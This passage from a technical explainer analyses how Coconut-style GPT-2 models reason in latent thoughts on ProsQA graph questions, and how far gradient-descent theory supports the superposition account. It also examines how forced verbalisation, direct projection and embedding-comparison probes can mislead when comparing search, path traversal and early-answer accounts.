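The construction doesn't explain how a model would learn these weights. The curriculum makes this more puzzling, because it supplies one gold path per question and never rewards the model for naming fompus or lorpus. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

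They study a simplified second layer with one adjustable number, $\mu$, which they call the index-matching logit. It controls how strongly a thought attends to edges whose source it contains. At zero, the model ignores the edges, and the larger $\mu$ becomes, the more strongly it favours nodes that those edges lead to. The score of node $v$ in the next thought is

$$\xi_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\left(\mathbb{1}\{v \in V_c\} + \mu\, d_v\right),$$

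where the first term is 1 for nodes already in the thought and 0 for others, and $d_v$ is the number of edges that lead to $v$ from nodes in the thought. A softmax over these scores gives the model's prediction, and the loss depends on the probability of the next gold node alone.

Zhu and colleagues show that training changes $\mu$ at a rate proportional to

$$d_{\text{gold}} - F(\mu).$$

Here $d_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold node's number of incoming edges from the thought, and $F(\mu)$ is the average number for a node drawn from the model's prediction. Training raises $\mu$ as long as $d_{\text{gold}}$ exceeds $F(\mu)$. But raising $\mu$ shifts the prediction toward nodes with many incoming edges, so $F(\mu)$ also rises. If some other node has more incoming edges than the gold node, $F(\mu)$ reaches $d_{\text{gold}}$ at a finite $\mu$, and training stops raising $\mu$ there. If the gold node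 has the most, or ties for the most, $\mu$ grows without limit, though perhaps only logarithmically.

The third hop of Tom's question meets the condition for a finite value. The thought holds seven nodes. The gold node, lempus, has one incoming edge from them, while brimpus and lorpus have two each. With these numbers in the formula, $\mu$ rises from zero and settles at about 1.7. The model then gives brimpus and lorpus 15 percent each, lempus 5 percent, and each node that can't be reached from Tom 3 percent. If $\mu$ grew without limit, brimpus and lorpus would get half the probability each and lempus would get none. The finite value leaves some probability on several branches, including the correct one, even though lempus was the only target in training.

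The gold node's weight is far from the highest in this example, so the model needs another way to pick the answer at the end. In a second part of the analysis, the model learns to add a bonus for the two candidates to the weights in the last thought. As in the hand-built construction, only the reachable candidate gets both the bonus and a weight from the thought. Training increases these two contributions in a ratio that lets this candidate score higher than any other node in the thought, as long as new graphs are no more lopsided than those in training.

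### How much the simplifications assume

Zhu and colleagues start their analysis with most of the mechanism in place. They assume that layer 1 already copies the ends of each edge and that the current thought is an equal-weight sum of the reachable set. They replace softmax attention in layer 2 with linear attention, which uses the inner products directly, and omit the feed-forward step. They also analyze one graph and one hop at a time, with the node labels shuffled in every possible way. This shuffling lets a single $\mu$ replace a separate weight on every node.

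Without the feed-forward step, the nodes in a thought don't keep equal weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that any positive $\mu$ gives every newly reachable node some weight, but nodes reached along several routes build up more. With $\mu = 1$, Tom's third thought would have weights of 4 on brimpus and lorpus, 3 on terpus and 1 on lempus. With a very large $\mu$, the nodes at the ends of paths with exactly three edges would dominate. These are brimpus, lorpus, lempus and yerpus, and they form the frontier as Cheng and Zhang define it. The same mechanism can therefore resemble either a store of everything reached or a moving frontier in Cheng and Zhang's sense, depending on $\mu$.

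To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a full two-layer model on three- and four-hop ProsQA questions and tracked a stand-in for $\mu$, the difference in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges. For the first thought, this difference rose to about 60 and levelled off after roughly 125 epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained a variant that rewarded any node on the frontier. They expected the difference to grow without limit in this variant, and it was still rising after 150 epochs.

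They take both results as confirmation, but the theorem fits the first thought poorly. At that point the search has reached only the start node, and each of its children has exactly one incoming edge from the thought. The gold child therefore always ties for the maximum, so the theorem predicts unlimited growth in $\mu$ under ordinary training too. In the simplified model, the ordinary loss and the frontier loss differ at this hop only by a constant, so $\mu$ should grow identically under both. Something the model leaves out must account for the observed difference in growth. Unlimited growth would also do no harm at the first hop, because tied children would share the probability equally.

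The accuracy figures also weaken the case that a bounded $\mu$ is important. The variant trained on the whole frontier answered 99.0 percent of the 419 test questions correctly, compared with 96.2 percent for ordinary training. The difference is about twelve questions, so it may not mean much, but the faster-growing scores did not prevent the model from finding answers.

A more basic limitation is that the simplified model can only search locally. Its one adjustable weight controls how strongly it follows edges, but can't help it work out which branch leads to a candidate. Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that even a twelve-layer transformer struggled to predict the shortest path when trained to write it out. But if a larger or pretrained model could identify the correct branch while reading the question, it could lower its loss by putting all the probability on the gold node, and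 training would no longer favor keeping several branches open.

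## How entity-distribution probes read a latent thought

A latent thought from GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers with no node names attached. To compare it with a search, a researcher needs to convert this vector into a score for each node in the graph. Forced verbalisation makes the model continue in words and records how likely it is to name each node. Direct projection applies the output layer to the vector itself. Embedding comparison measures how well the vector matches each node's embedding. These procedures can give different results for the same model because they measure at different places and group the nodes differently.

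### Forced verbalisation

Hao and colleagues used this method to draw their search trees. The researcher gives the model a question, lets it compute $k$ latent thoughts, and then inserts the marker that ends latent mode, even if the model would normally compute more. Through its training curriculum, the model has learned to continue with step $k+1$ of the written solution. When $k \geq 1$, that step usually begins with "Every" and the name of a concept.

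Aswal and colleagues supply the word "Every" themselves and calculate the probability that a given name follows. If the name of node $v$ consists of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_m$, its score after $k$ thoughts is

$$p_k(v) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(s_j \mid \text{question},\ k \text{ thoughts},\ \text{"Every"},\ s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}).$$

They calculate this for the nodes at depth $\max(k, 1)$, which are the start node's children after one thought and its grandchildren after two. They don't rescale the scores, so the scores add up to the candidates' total probability.

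Here is an invented example for Tom's question after two thoughts. Suppose the tokenizer splits "lorpus" into "l", "or" and "pus", with probabilities of 0.04, 0.50 and 1.00. Lorpus then scores their product, 0.02. If brimpus scores 0.60, fompus 0.10 and gerpus 0.08, the four candidates total 0.80, and the other 0.20 belongs to other nodes and words. Only brimpus and gerpus lead to the target, lempus, and together they score 0.68.

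A probe that used only the first token would give lorpus 0.04 in this example. If lempus also began with the token "l", it would get the same 0.04, and the probe could not distinguish the correct answer from a dead end.

The bigger difficulty is that the forced sentence doesn't suit every node:

| Thoughts | What the curriculum trains the model to write next | Candidates | Candidates with a sentence starting "Every ..." |
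|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom is a terpus | terpus, dumpus | terpus |
| 1 | Every terpus is a brimpus | terpus, dumpus | terpus |
| 2 | Every brimpus is a lempus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | fompus, gerpus, brimpus |
| 3 | the answer | lempus, yerpus | none |

Dumpus has no outgoing edges, so no sentence in the question begins with "Every dumpus". A model could prefer terpus to dumpus after one thought just by checking how the sentences begin. For the same reason, a model that held lorpus in its second thought might still give it almost no probability after "Every".

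After three thoughts, both candidates are leaves and the written solution has no steps left, so forcing the word "Every" makes the model start a sentence that its training on this question never included. Forcing "Every" with no thoughts doesn't match the training text either, because the solution starts with "Tom is a". The method matches that text only from one thought up to one fewer than the number of steps in the solution. For Tom, only the readings after one and two thoughts qualify, and only the second offers a choice between several nodes that could start a sentence.

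This also affects averages over the data set. Aswal and colleagues include a question at a given depth if it has at least two candidates there. This leaves 461 questions after one thought, 486 after two, 439 after three and 182 after four. Only 26 qualify after five thoughts and 3 after six, so they leave those depths out of their main analysis. The criterion does not exclude questions whose written solution has already ended, so the readings after three and four thoughts may combine questions where the model should write another step with questions where it should give the answer.

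### A trained output

Forced verbalisation measures something the curriculum trains. A high score for brimpus after two thoughts therefore shows that training worked, but not how the model found brimpus or whether the latent thoughts contained it. The model processes the closing marker and the word "Every" before it names a concept. Each of these positions passes through all twelve layers and can attend to the question, so the model could work out the next step there.

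Hao and colleagues train for five epochs on each stage and then stay in the last stage until epoch 50, so the model last practised continuing after a single thought at epoch 10, 40 epochs before the probe tests it. A low score could therefore mean that the thought lacks the node, or that the model has partly forgotten how to write solutions from that point. Aswal and colleagues also train a variant that samples other stages with a probability of 0.3, which should keep the model practising that skill.

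Hao and colleagues interpret the scores as a value function, an estimate of each node's potential to lead to the correct answer. But the model is trained to predict the solution text, and a node's probability of appearing next in that text can differ from its value. For example, gerpus leads to lempus, so its value should be high. The solution in the data set takes the shorter route through brimpus, so a model that predicted the text perfectly would give gerpus a probability of zero. If two branches both led to the answer, both could have the maximum value, but their probabilities could not add up to more than one.

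### Direct projection

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply the output layer at each latent position, without returning the model to text. With $h_t$ as the last hidden state at position $t$ and $V$ as the set of nodes in the graph, the method first computes $p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$ over the whole vocabulary. It then keeps only the nodes and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p_t(u)}.$$

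Finally, it adds up the rescaled probabilities in the four categories: correct next node, wrong neighbours, target and other.

For Tom, the categories contain these nodes:

| Step | Current node | Correct next | Wrong neighbours | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom | terpus | dumpus | lempus | 15 nodes |
| 2 | terpus | brimpus | fompus, lorpus, perhaps gerpus | lempus | 13 nodes, or 14 with gerpus |
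| 3 | brimpus | lempus, which is also the target | none | lempus | 17 nodes |

Gerpus is still hard to classify as right or wrong. A program that treated every other child of terpus as a wrong neighbour would count it as an error, but the target-reaching measure that Aswal and colleagues use with forced verbalisation would count it as correct.

At the third step, the categories no longer match the frontier. A breadth-first search reaches lempus and yerpus at the same time. But yerpus counts as "other", along with Alex and every node that Tom can't reach, because it is a child of fompus and the current node on the gold path is now brimpus. The method follows only the gold path and its immediate neighbours, so once a search goes a step further down a wrong branch, its progress looks the same as noise in the plot.

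Scrompus, the wrong answer, is counted as "other" at every step. If a model split its probability about evenly between the two candidate answers, the plot would show that probability divided between "target" and "other". A reader could not tell from the plot that all of the "other" probability belonged to one node.

The categories also have to include the kind of answer the model gives. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the method to ProntoQA, where the answer is True or False, most of the rescaled probability ended up in "other". They tracked the probabilities of True and False instead.

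### What rescaling hides

The following numbers are invented. They show the output layer's probabilities at one latent position in Tom's question.

| Token | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| marker that introduces the answer | 95% | removed |
| other words and punctuation | 3% | removed |
| lempus | 1.5% | 75% |
| brimpus | 0.2% | 10% |
| the other sixteen nodes together | 0.3% | 15% |

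The nodes together have only 2 percent of the probability, but lempus has 75 percent after rescaling. The plot would look the same if the nodes had 90 percent and lempus had 67.5 percent before rescaling.

Real models can produce readings like the one in the table. In the ProsQA examples that Aswal and colleagues print for their fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut, the most likely token at every latent position is the marker that introduces the answer. This doesn't refute the results of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, because Aswal and colleagues trained a different copy of the model and don't report how much probability is left for the nodes. But it means that a rescaled plot should include the nodes' total probability.

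There is a good argument for rescaling all the same. If $w_v$ is the output layer's row for node $v$, the formula simplifies to

$$q_t(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(w_u \cdot h_t)}.$$

Rescaling cancels out the rest of the vocabulary, so it preserves the ratio between any two nodes, which is 7.5 to 1 for lempus and brimpus in the table. A low total probability across the nodes before rescaling may only mean that a node's name is unlikely to come next, so it doesn't show that the vector lacks information about nodes. The ratio can show which node the vector makes more likely, but calling 75 percent the model's "belief" suggests more commitment than the original probabilities support.

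### An output layer used outside its training

Hao and colleagues leave the latent positions out of the loss, so training never directly teaches the output layer to predict tokens there. Direct projection is still well defined, since the last hidden state has already passed through the model's final normalization and is the same kind of vector that the output layer receives when the model writes text. But the model could store a node in a form that later layers can use and the output layer can't decode, so direct projection may miss a node that is there.

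Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, train models from random weights to name a gold-path node right after the latent thoughts, mixing in data from the previous stage with a probability of 0.1. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the same kind of training. The loss directly rewards the output layer for naming nodes, so the same projection reads something close to a trained output in these models but an untrained by-product in the other group. This could make the two plots differ even if both groups of models had the same information in their latent thoughts.

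Names with several tokens cause a further problem when probing the fine-tuned models, because a latent position directly gives the probability of only the first token. Getting the second token's probability would require feeding in the first, which takes the model out of latent mode. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues do not say in the paper how they combine the tokens of a name. Using first tokens alone would count the same probability twice whenever two names start with the same token. Adding the probabilities of all the tokens in a name would make names harder to distinguish, because nearly every concept in Tom's question ends in "pus". If the first tokens of lempus and fompus had probabilities of 1.0 and 0.2 percent, and the shared ending had 2.0 percent, lempus would lead by 5 to 1 on first tokens but only by about 1.4 to 1 on the sums.

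Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare Coconut with a model that writes its reasoning, but the comparison isn't entirely even. They probe Coconut on all 300 validation questions and the writing model on only the first 50, because probing full written solutions takes more computation. They also feed the writing model the correct solution as it goes along (teacher forcing), but give Coconut no such help. With "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a" already in view, the writing model only has to look up one edge to name brimpus. Its plot shows what step-by-step traversal looks like under this probe, but the supplied solution keeps the model on the correct path.

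### Embedding comparison

Zhu and colleagues measure the inner product between the $i$-th latent thought $t_i$ and the embedding $u_v$ of each node:

$$s_i(v) = \langle t_i, u_v \rangle.$$

Under their two-layer construction, all nodes reachable within $i$ steps should have equal scores, and the rest should score zero. To check whether trained models match this prediction, they plot the scores for four groups: nodes not reachable within $i$ steps, reachable nodes, frontier nodes, and optimal nodes, which are the frontier nodes on the gold path.

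Every optimal node is also a frontier node, and every frontier node is also reachable, so a high score for an optimal node raises the average of all three groups. The table shows the average scores for Tom's second thought, assuming that the vector has length 1, the embeddings are orthonormal, and the thought stores only the nodes listed, with equal weights.

| Nodes in the second thought | Optimal | Frontier | Reachable | Not reachable |
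|---|---|---|---|---|
| all seven reachable nodes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| the four frontier nodes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
| brimpus alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |

A model that followed only the gold path would produce the last row, with the averages falling steadily from optimal to not reachable. A model that searched every branch but favoured the correct one would give the same order, so averages alone can't separate the two. The test is whether fompus, gerpus and lorpus score higher than nodes outside the frontier. Zhu and colleagues plot full distributions as well as averages, and they report a raised score for frontier nodes off the gold path.

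Similar embeddings can also mislead this method. If the embeddings of brimpus and scrompus had an inner product of 0.3, a thought containing only brimpus would score 0.3 on scrompus. The construction rules this out by assuming orthonormal embeddings, but trained embeddings may not be orthonormal.

In GPT-2, embedding comparison and direct projection are closely related because the model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so $w_v$ and $u_v$ are the same vector. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite this to justify reading the projection as a measure of similarity between a thought and each token. However, the softmax can turn small differences between inner products into large differences in probability. Suppose brimpus has an inner product of 12 with a thought, the other three frontier nodes have 10 each, and the rest have 0. The inner products suggest that the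 thought contains the four nodes in similar amounts, but after the softmax, brimpus has 71 percent of the probability. If the same vector were half as long, brimpus would have 47 percent. An apparent collapse onto one node can therefore reflect the vector's length as well as its content.

Zhu and colleagues also measure attention. As the model computes each thought, they sum the attention that each edge receives across all heads in the second layer, and group the edges by whether their source node is reachable, on the frontier or on the gold path. This shows which edges the model attends to when producing the next thought, whereas the inner products show only what a thought contains.

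The numbering of latent thoughts can also be off by one, because the hidden state at the opening marker is both the output of a position before any latent thought and the first latent thought itself. One researcher might label it step 0 and another step 1. Solutions have only three to six hops, so an error of one step could make a model that keeps up with the search appear to be a hop ahead or behind.

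### Uncertainty and parallel search

Finding several nodes in one latent thought with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model is exploring several branches, because language models spread their probability whenever the next word is uncertain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. By this definition, an ordinary GPT-2 that assigns similar probabilities to "sofa" and "couch" is in superposition, even though it isn't performing a search.

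A model that can't predict which of terpus's four children leads to lempus should give each one 25 percent, and a model about to expand all four in parallel could give the same probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also train a variant called Coconut-BFS, in which the target at stage $i$ is a randomly chosen frontier node. The loss is then lowest when the model gives every frontier node the same probability, however it produces that output.

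Even a model that has fully solved the graph may spread its probability over several nodes if the question has more than one shortest path. If "Every lorpus is a lempus" were added to Tom's question, Tom could reach lempus in three hops through either brimpus or lorpus. If nothing in the question reveals which path the data set chose, the best prediction for the second step is 50 percent each. This split reflects uncertainty only about which path was written down. If the written path went through brimpus, a probe that followed it would classify lorpus as a wrong neighbour and record apparent exploration. Researchers can avoid this by testing only questions with a single shortest path, or by counting the nodes on every shortest path as correct.

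Averaging across questions creates another false impression of parallel search. Suppose that in 100 questions like Tom's, each latent thought contains a single node, which is the correct next node in 60 questions and a wrong neighbour in 40. The average plot would show 60 percent "correct next" and 40 percent "wrong neighbours", just as it would if every thought held both nodes in those proportions. Hao and colleagues avoid this by ranking the candidates within each question, then plotting the combined probability of the top one, two and three across the test set. Their plots show whether individual thoughts spread probability over several candidates, but not why.

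Following a wrong branch over consecutive thoughts would give better evidence. In Tom's graph, the only edge into yerpus comes from fompus. If the model is expanding every node in its second thought, yerpus should appear in the third. Uncertainty about the second step alone would not be expected to lead to yerpus, because no written solution includes it. Direct projection puts yerpus in "other", so its four categories hide one of the most informative nodes in the graph. Finding yerpus at the right time would still be a correlation, since the model could have worked out its depth while reading the question. To show that yerpus came from fompus, a researcher would have to change the second thought.

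### What each account predicts

Besides a search and an early answer, the probes could reveal a step-by-step traversal, in which each thought holds one node of the gold path. For Tom's question, with equal weights on all the stored nodes and gerpus counted as a wrong neighbour, the stored weight would fall into the four categories as follows:

| Account | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
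| search that keeps all reached nodes | 33% next, 33% wrong, 33% other | 14% next, 43% wrong, 43% other | 11% target, 89% other |
| search that keeps only the frontier | 50% next, 50% wrong | 25% next, 75% wrong | 50% target, 50% other |
| traversal of one path | 100% next | 100% next | 100% target |
| early answer carried forward | 100% target | 100% target | 100% target |

A perfect search that kept all reached nodes would have 89 percent of its weight in "other" at the third thought, which a researcher could easily mistake for a failure to keep track of the question. The first two thoughts distinguish a traversal from an early answer most clearly, because from the third thought on, both predict the target.

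A real model may weight the nodes unequally. Hao and colleagues propose a search that favours promising branches, and its pattern would lie between the table's search rows and its traversal row. The more strongly the model favours the correct branch, the harder it is to distinguish a weighted search from a traversal. Anyone claiming that a model searches therefore needs to specify how much weight the other branches must have. If any amount above zero counts, almost no result could refute the claim, because a softmax never gives a node a probability of exactly zero.

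Aswal and colleagues derive a more specific signature from Hao and colleagues' account. They expect early thoughts to spread probability over several candidates. With more thoughts, the probability on target-reaching nodes should rise, and entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, should fall. This signature fits a search that gradually drops poor branches, but not the equal-weight search in the construction. With equal weights on Tom's frontier, target-reaching nodes hold half the probability at every hop: terpus is one of two nodes, gerpus and brimpus are two of four, and lempus is one of two. Entropy rises from one bit to two, then returns to one. A model that doesn't search, but for which later steps are easier to predict, would match the expected signature better than this search does.

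The predictions also depend on the probe. A model might trace Tom's whole path while it reads the question, then carry the target, lempus, through all its latent thoughts. Direct projection would show lempus from the first thought onward. Forced verbalisation would show terpus after one thought and brimpus after two, because the model has already computed the path and the curriculum trained it to write those steps. One researcher could report an early answer and another a step-by-step advance through the graph, and both readings would be accurate. Studies with different probes can therefore disagree about Coconut even if the models behaved the same way.

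### Limits that all these probes share

Similar problems have long affected probing research, which often involves training a small classifier to recover some property from a model's hidden states. Aswal and colleagues cite Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) for the point that a probe can reveal correlated structure without establishing a mechanism. This limitation applies to all three procedures here and to representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between whole vectors.

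They cite Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), among other works, on false positives in interpretability. A control task gives the classifier arbitrary labels to learn. If it learns those nearly as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones may reflect its own ability to learn more than the information in the hidden states.

Suppose a hidden state contained terpus and, separately, the fact that terpus has an edge to brimpus. A flexible trained classifier could combine the two and output brimpus even if the model had not made that hop. None of the three procedures trains a classifier, so they avoid this problem, but they miss nodes stored in an unfamiliar form, which a trained classifier might find.

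Probes without a classifier need controls too. To get a baseline, Aswal and colleagues run forced verbalisation on a GPT-2 that hasn't been trained on ProsQA. They also run it on pause-as-thought, the filler-token control without recurrence. If its readings resemble Coconut's, the recurrence isn't needed to produce them. A researcher could also borrow the idea of arbitrary labels by comparing the frontier with random sets of the same number of nodes. For Tom's second thought, the frontier is fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, so the random sets would each have four nodes. A stricter version would draw the sets only from nodes that Tom can reach, since a vector may favour those nodes without encoding how many hops away they are.

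## What the probes show in fine-tuned language models and in control models

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 on ProsQA, and its probe scores resembled a search that starts wide and then narrows. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later probed a GPT-2 trained the same way and found that the answer already scored highest at the first latent position. Aswal and colleagues then got the search-like scores from a model without recurrence. These results can all be correct, because the probes read different positions and the training curriculum can produce much of the pattern by itself.

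### The search tree for Alex

The most vivid evidence for search comes from a single test question about Alex, who has four children in the graph: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. Hao and colleagues used forced verbalisation, which makes the model continue in words after a chosen number of latent thoughts. After one thought, lempus has the highest score, 0.33. After two, rorpus, a child of grimpus, has the highest score, 0.87.

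The model's written output also changes with the number of thoughts. If it has to start writing after one thought, it produces a path that ends at an irrelevant concept, but after two it solves the question. A GPT-2 trained to write out every step reaches a dead end on the same question and invents the edge "Every yumpus is a rempus".

Hao and colleagues cite this switch as a sign of breadth-first rather than greedy search, but lempus was barely ahead after one thought. Its probability of 0.33 shows only a weak preference, since an even split among four children would give each up to 0.25.

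The switch could also have a simpler explanation. The question remains in the model's context throughout, so the model could compute the second step from the question without using its first thought and still arrive at rorpus. The example is evidence against a model that selects lempus and can't switch, but it doesn't show that information about grimpus passed from the first thought to the second.

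### Measurements over the whole test set

Hao and colleagues write that the pattern extends beyond this example, and they support this with two analyses of the 500 test questions. The first plots the combined scores of the top one, two and three candidates. After one thought, the three curves are clearly separated, so the second and third candidates hold a noticeable share. The curves are closer together after two thoughts, which they interpret as a move from parallel exploration to a more focused search.

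The curves come together when the model is confident. In the rorpus example, it puts 0.87 on one node, which leaves at most 0.13 for all other candidates combined. The curves would also converge if every candidate had a score near zero, so their height matters as much as the gaps between them.

The second analysis compares each node's score with its height, meaning its distance from a leaf. Nodes near a leaf get more accurate scores, high if they lead to the answer and low if they don't. Scores for nodes further up are more ambiguous. Hao and colleagues argue that this is why latent reasoning helps with planning, since a model that delays its choice can make it near the end of a branch, where fewer possibilities remain.

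The main text defines height as the shortest distance to a leaf, but the caption of the search tree defines it as the longest. In the question of whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, terpus has height 1 under the first definition, because its child lorpus is a leaf. It has height 3 under the second, because its longest path runs through gerpus and brimpus to lempus. Brimpus has height 1 under both, so whether terpus should be harder to judge than brimpus depends on the definition.

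The probe also makes leaves easy to score correctly, because the forced word "Every" never precedes a leaf in the question. A dead end such as dumpus should therefore score close to zero even if the model encodes nothing about where branches lead, and the analysis would count that low score as an accurate judgement.

On the test set, the model answers correctly more often when it uses more latent thoughts before it writes, and it invents fewer edges and reaches fewer wrong concepts. A search would produce this improvement, but so would the training schedule. The model was trained most recently on the final stage, which uses six thoughts, so it should perform best there.

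### The target at the first latent position

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained their own GPT-2 with the same curriculum. It reached 99.0 percent accuracy on the validation questions, compared with 85.3 percent for a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning. They then read the latent thoughts by direct projection, which applies the output layer at each latent position.

In the fine-tuned Coconut model, the target has the largest share of the node probability from step 0 to the end. In the writing model, the correct next node has the largest share during the early steps, and the target does so only at the last step. The plots in the main text cover questions with five-step solutions, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report the same contrast for three- and four-step solutions.

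A search that advances one hop per thought would not easily explain this timing. If step 0 is the marker that opens latent mode, as the numbering suggests, the model has not yet received any thought as input, and it has received only one if the numbering is off by one. The answer to a five-hop question must therefore have become available in one or two forward passes.

Simple copying of names from the end of the question wouldn't explain the result either. Both candidate answers appear there, so copying should raise the shares of both. The plots count the wrong candidate as "other", and the target has a larger share than that whole category. The model has therefore already separated the right candidate from the wrong one, though the probe can't show whether it followed edges or used a shortcut.

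The five-step plots must be based on small samples. Of the 300 validation questions used for Coconut, 257 have solutions of three or four hops, so at most 43 have longer ones. If the proportion is the same among the 50 questions used for the writing model, only about seven of them have longer solutions. The four-step plots should be based on more questions, so they are better evidence for the same contrast.

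All the GPT-2 results also come from one training run, with random seed 0. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained three SmolLM2 models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated the removal test to check that accuracy holds without latent thoughts. This replication supports their general account, but they did not repeat the probe on these models.

### Where the early answer is missing

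Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a different pattern on 17 of the 500 test questions, which the model answers correctly with its latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these, "other" nodes have about 70 percent of the node probability and the target has only 25 to 35 percent. The researchers suggest the latent thoughts may matter when the model doesn't get its answer from the question alone.

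These 17 questions are the most promising place to look for a search, but they can't confirm one, because "other" combines nodes that a search would visit with nodes that are out of reach. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also chose questions that the model gets wrong without its thoughts, so the target is likely to be weak at the start. It would be more useful to measure whether the nodes in "other" move outward through the graph from one thought to the next.

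On ProntoQA, the older data set with true-or-false answers, the model puts about 93 percent of its probability for the two labels on the correct one before the latent thoughts begin. This share falls to about 60 percent during the thoughts and recovers at the position after them. The high starting share is consistent with the model choosing an answer early, but the drop is harder to reconcile with the model simply copying that answer from one thought to the next.

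Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the model shifts probability around during the latent thoughts without doing productive work. The reading may also be less reliable at those positions, because the output layer is never trained to predict words there. The correct label regains its probability afterwards, so a low reading during the thoughts doesn't mean the model has lost the answer.

The logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier layers of the network, shows low entropy in every layer at Coconut's latent positions. In the writing model, entropy starts high and falls by layers 8 and 9. Coconut's low entropy looks like early commitment, but it is measured over the whole vocabulary, so the model could be confident about a formatting token. A latent thought also enters the first layer as a last-layer state that may already strongly favour one token, so low entropy in the early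 layers could come from that input and provide little evidence about the graph.

### Two readings from one model

After one latent thought, Hao and colleagues' model gives its highest score to a child of the start node, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model favours the final answer. The same model could produce both results, because forced verbalisation reads a position after the latent thought. At that position, the model can work out the next step from the question even if the latent thought holds only the answer.

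Two probes give different results on the same weights in Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model. In their printed ProsQA examples, direct projection returns the marker that introduces the answer at every latent position. Forced verbalisation returns graph nodes, with scores that become sharper with depth. Direct projection alone would therefore suggest that the model is ready to answer, even though forced verbalisation suggests that it is working through the graph.

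A model can have the answer and still put a wrong child first, as happened with lempus in Alex's question, because the answer doesn't reveal the path. If the model picks the right candidate by a statistical regularity, it may never identify the first step. Even if it traced the path while reading the question, it has to recover the first step later, in a format it may have partly forgotten.

Defenders of the search account can reply that the output layer may fail to decode a frontier that later layers can use. Direct projection would then show the target because the target is easy to decode. Forced verbalisation has the model translate its latent thoughts into words, so it could reveal branches that direct projection misses. But it supports this reply only if its readings depend on the latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues tested this by running the same probe on models that each lack some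 part of Coconut.

### The control models

Hao and colleagues had already trained one such control, a pause-as-thought model that uses learned filler tokens in place of latent thoughts. It scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA, against 97.0 percent for Coconut. They concluded that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task. But their search tree and test-set analyses cover only the Coconut model.

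Aswal and colleagues applied forced verbalisation to six versions of GPT-2. One uses CODI, a self-distillation method in which a model learns from its own written reasoning to compress it into latent thoughts. Another is the Coconut variant whose perturbed curriculum samples other stages with probability 0.3.

| Model | Feeds thoughts back | Training on ProsQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | no | none | 2.4% |
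| Written reasoning | no | full written solutions | 79.0% |
| Pause-as-thought | no | staged curriculum | 95.4% |
| Coconut | yes | staged curriculum | 98.0% |
| Perturbed Coconut | yes | staged curriculum with mixed stages | 96.0% |
| CODI | yes | self-distillation | about 80% |

The first two models don't produce latent thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues insert thought positions into their input. With zero thoughts, the candidates are the start node's children, as they are after one thought.

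The next table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate was one that leads to the target, in percent.

| Model | 0 thoughts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 57.7 |
| Written reasoning | 84.2 | 83.9 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 70.3 |
| Pause-as-thought | 65.1 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Coconut | 63.8 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
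| CODI | 64.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals mostly extend about 3 to 5 points either way, and up to 7 points after four thoughts, where only 182 questions have at least two candidates.

Entropy is on a scale from 0, with everything on one candidate, to 1, with all candidates equal:

| Model | 0 thoughts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-2 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
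| Written reasoning | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Pause-as-thought | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Coconut | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

As expected, Coconut's entropy falls from 0.47 after one thought to 0.14 after four, and its top candidate becomes more reliable. Aswal and colleagues also report that the probability on nodes leading to the target rises. The pause-as-thought model shows the same pattern without recurrence, and after two thoughts its top candidate is correct about eight percentage points more often than Coconut's.

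A pause model can produce a series of nodes that moves outward because its curriculum trained it to write step $k+1$ after $k$ filler tokens. The number of fillers identifies the step, and the question contains everything else the model needs. Coconut has the same cue. The written-reasoning model never learned to treat a thought position as replacing a step, and its readings get worse beyond the first depth.

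### The readings after one thought

At the start of the series, Coconut scores below a GPT-2 with no ProsQA training. After one thought, Coconut's top candidate leads to the target in 65.1 percent of questions, against 68.8 percent for the base model. With no thoughts, the base model is well ahead, at 81.3 percent. The word "Every" probably helps the base model avoid dead ends.

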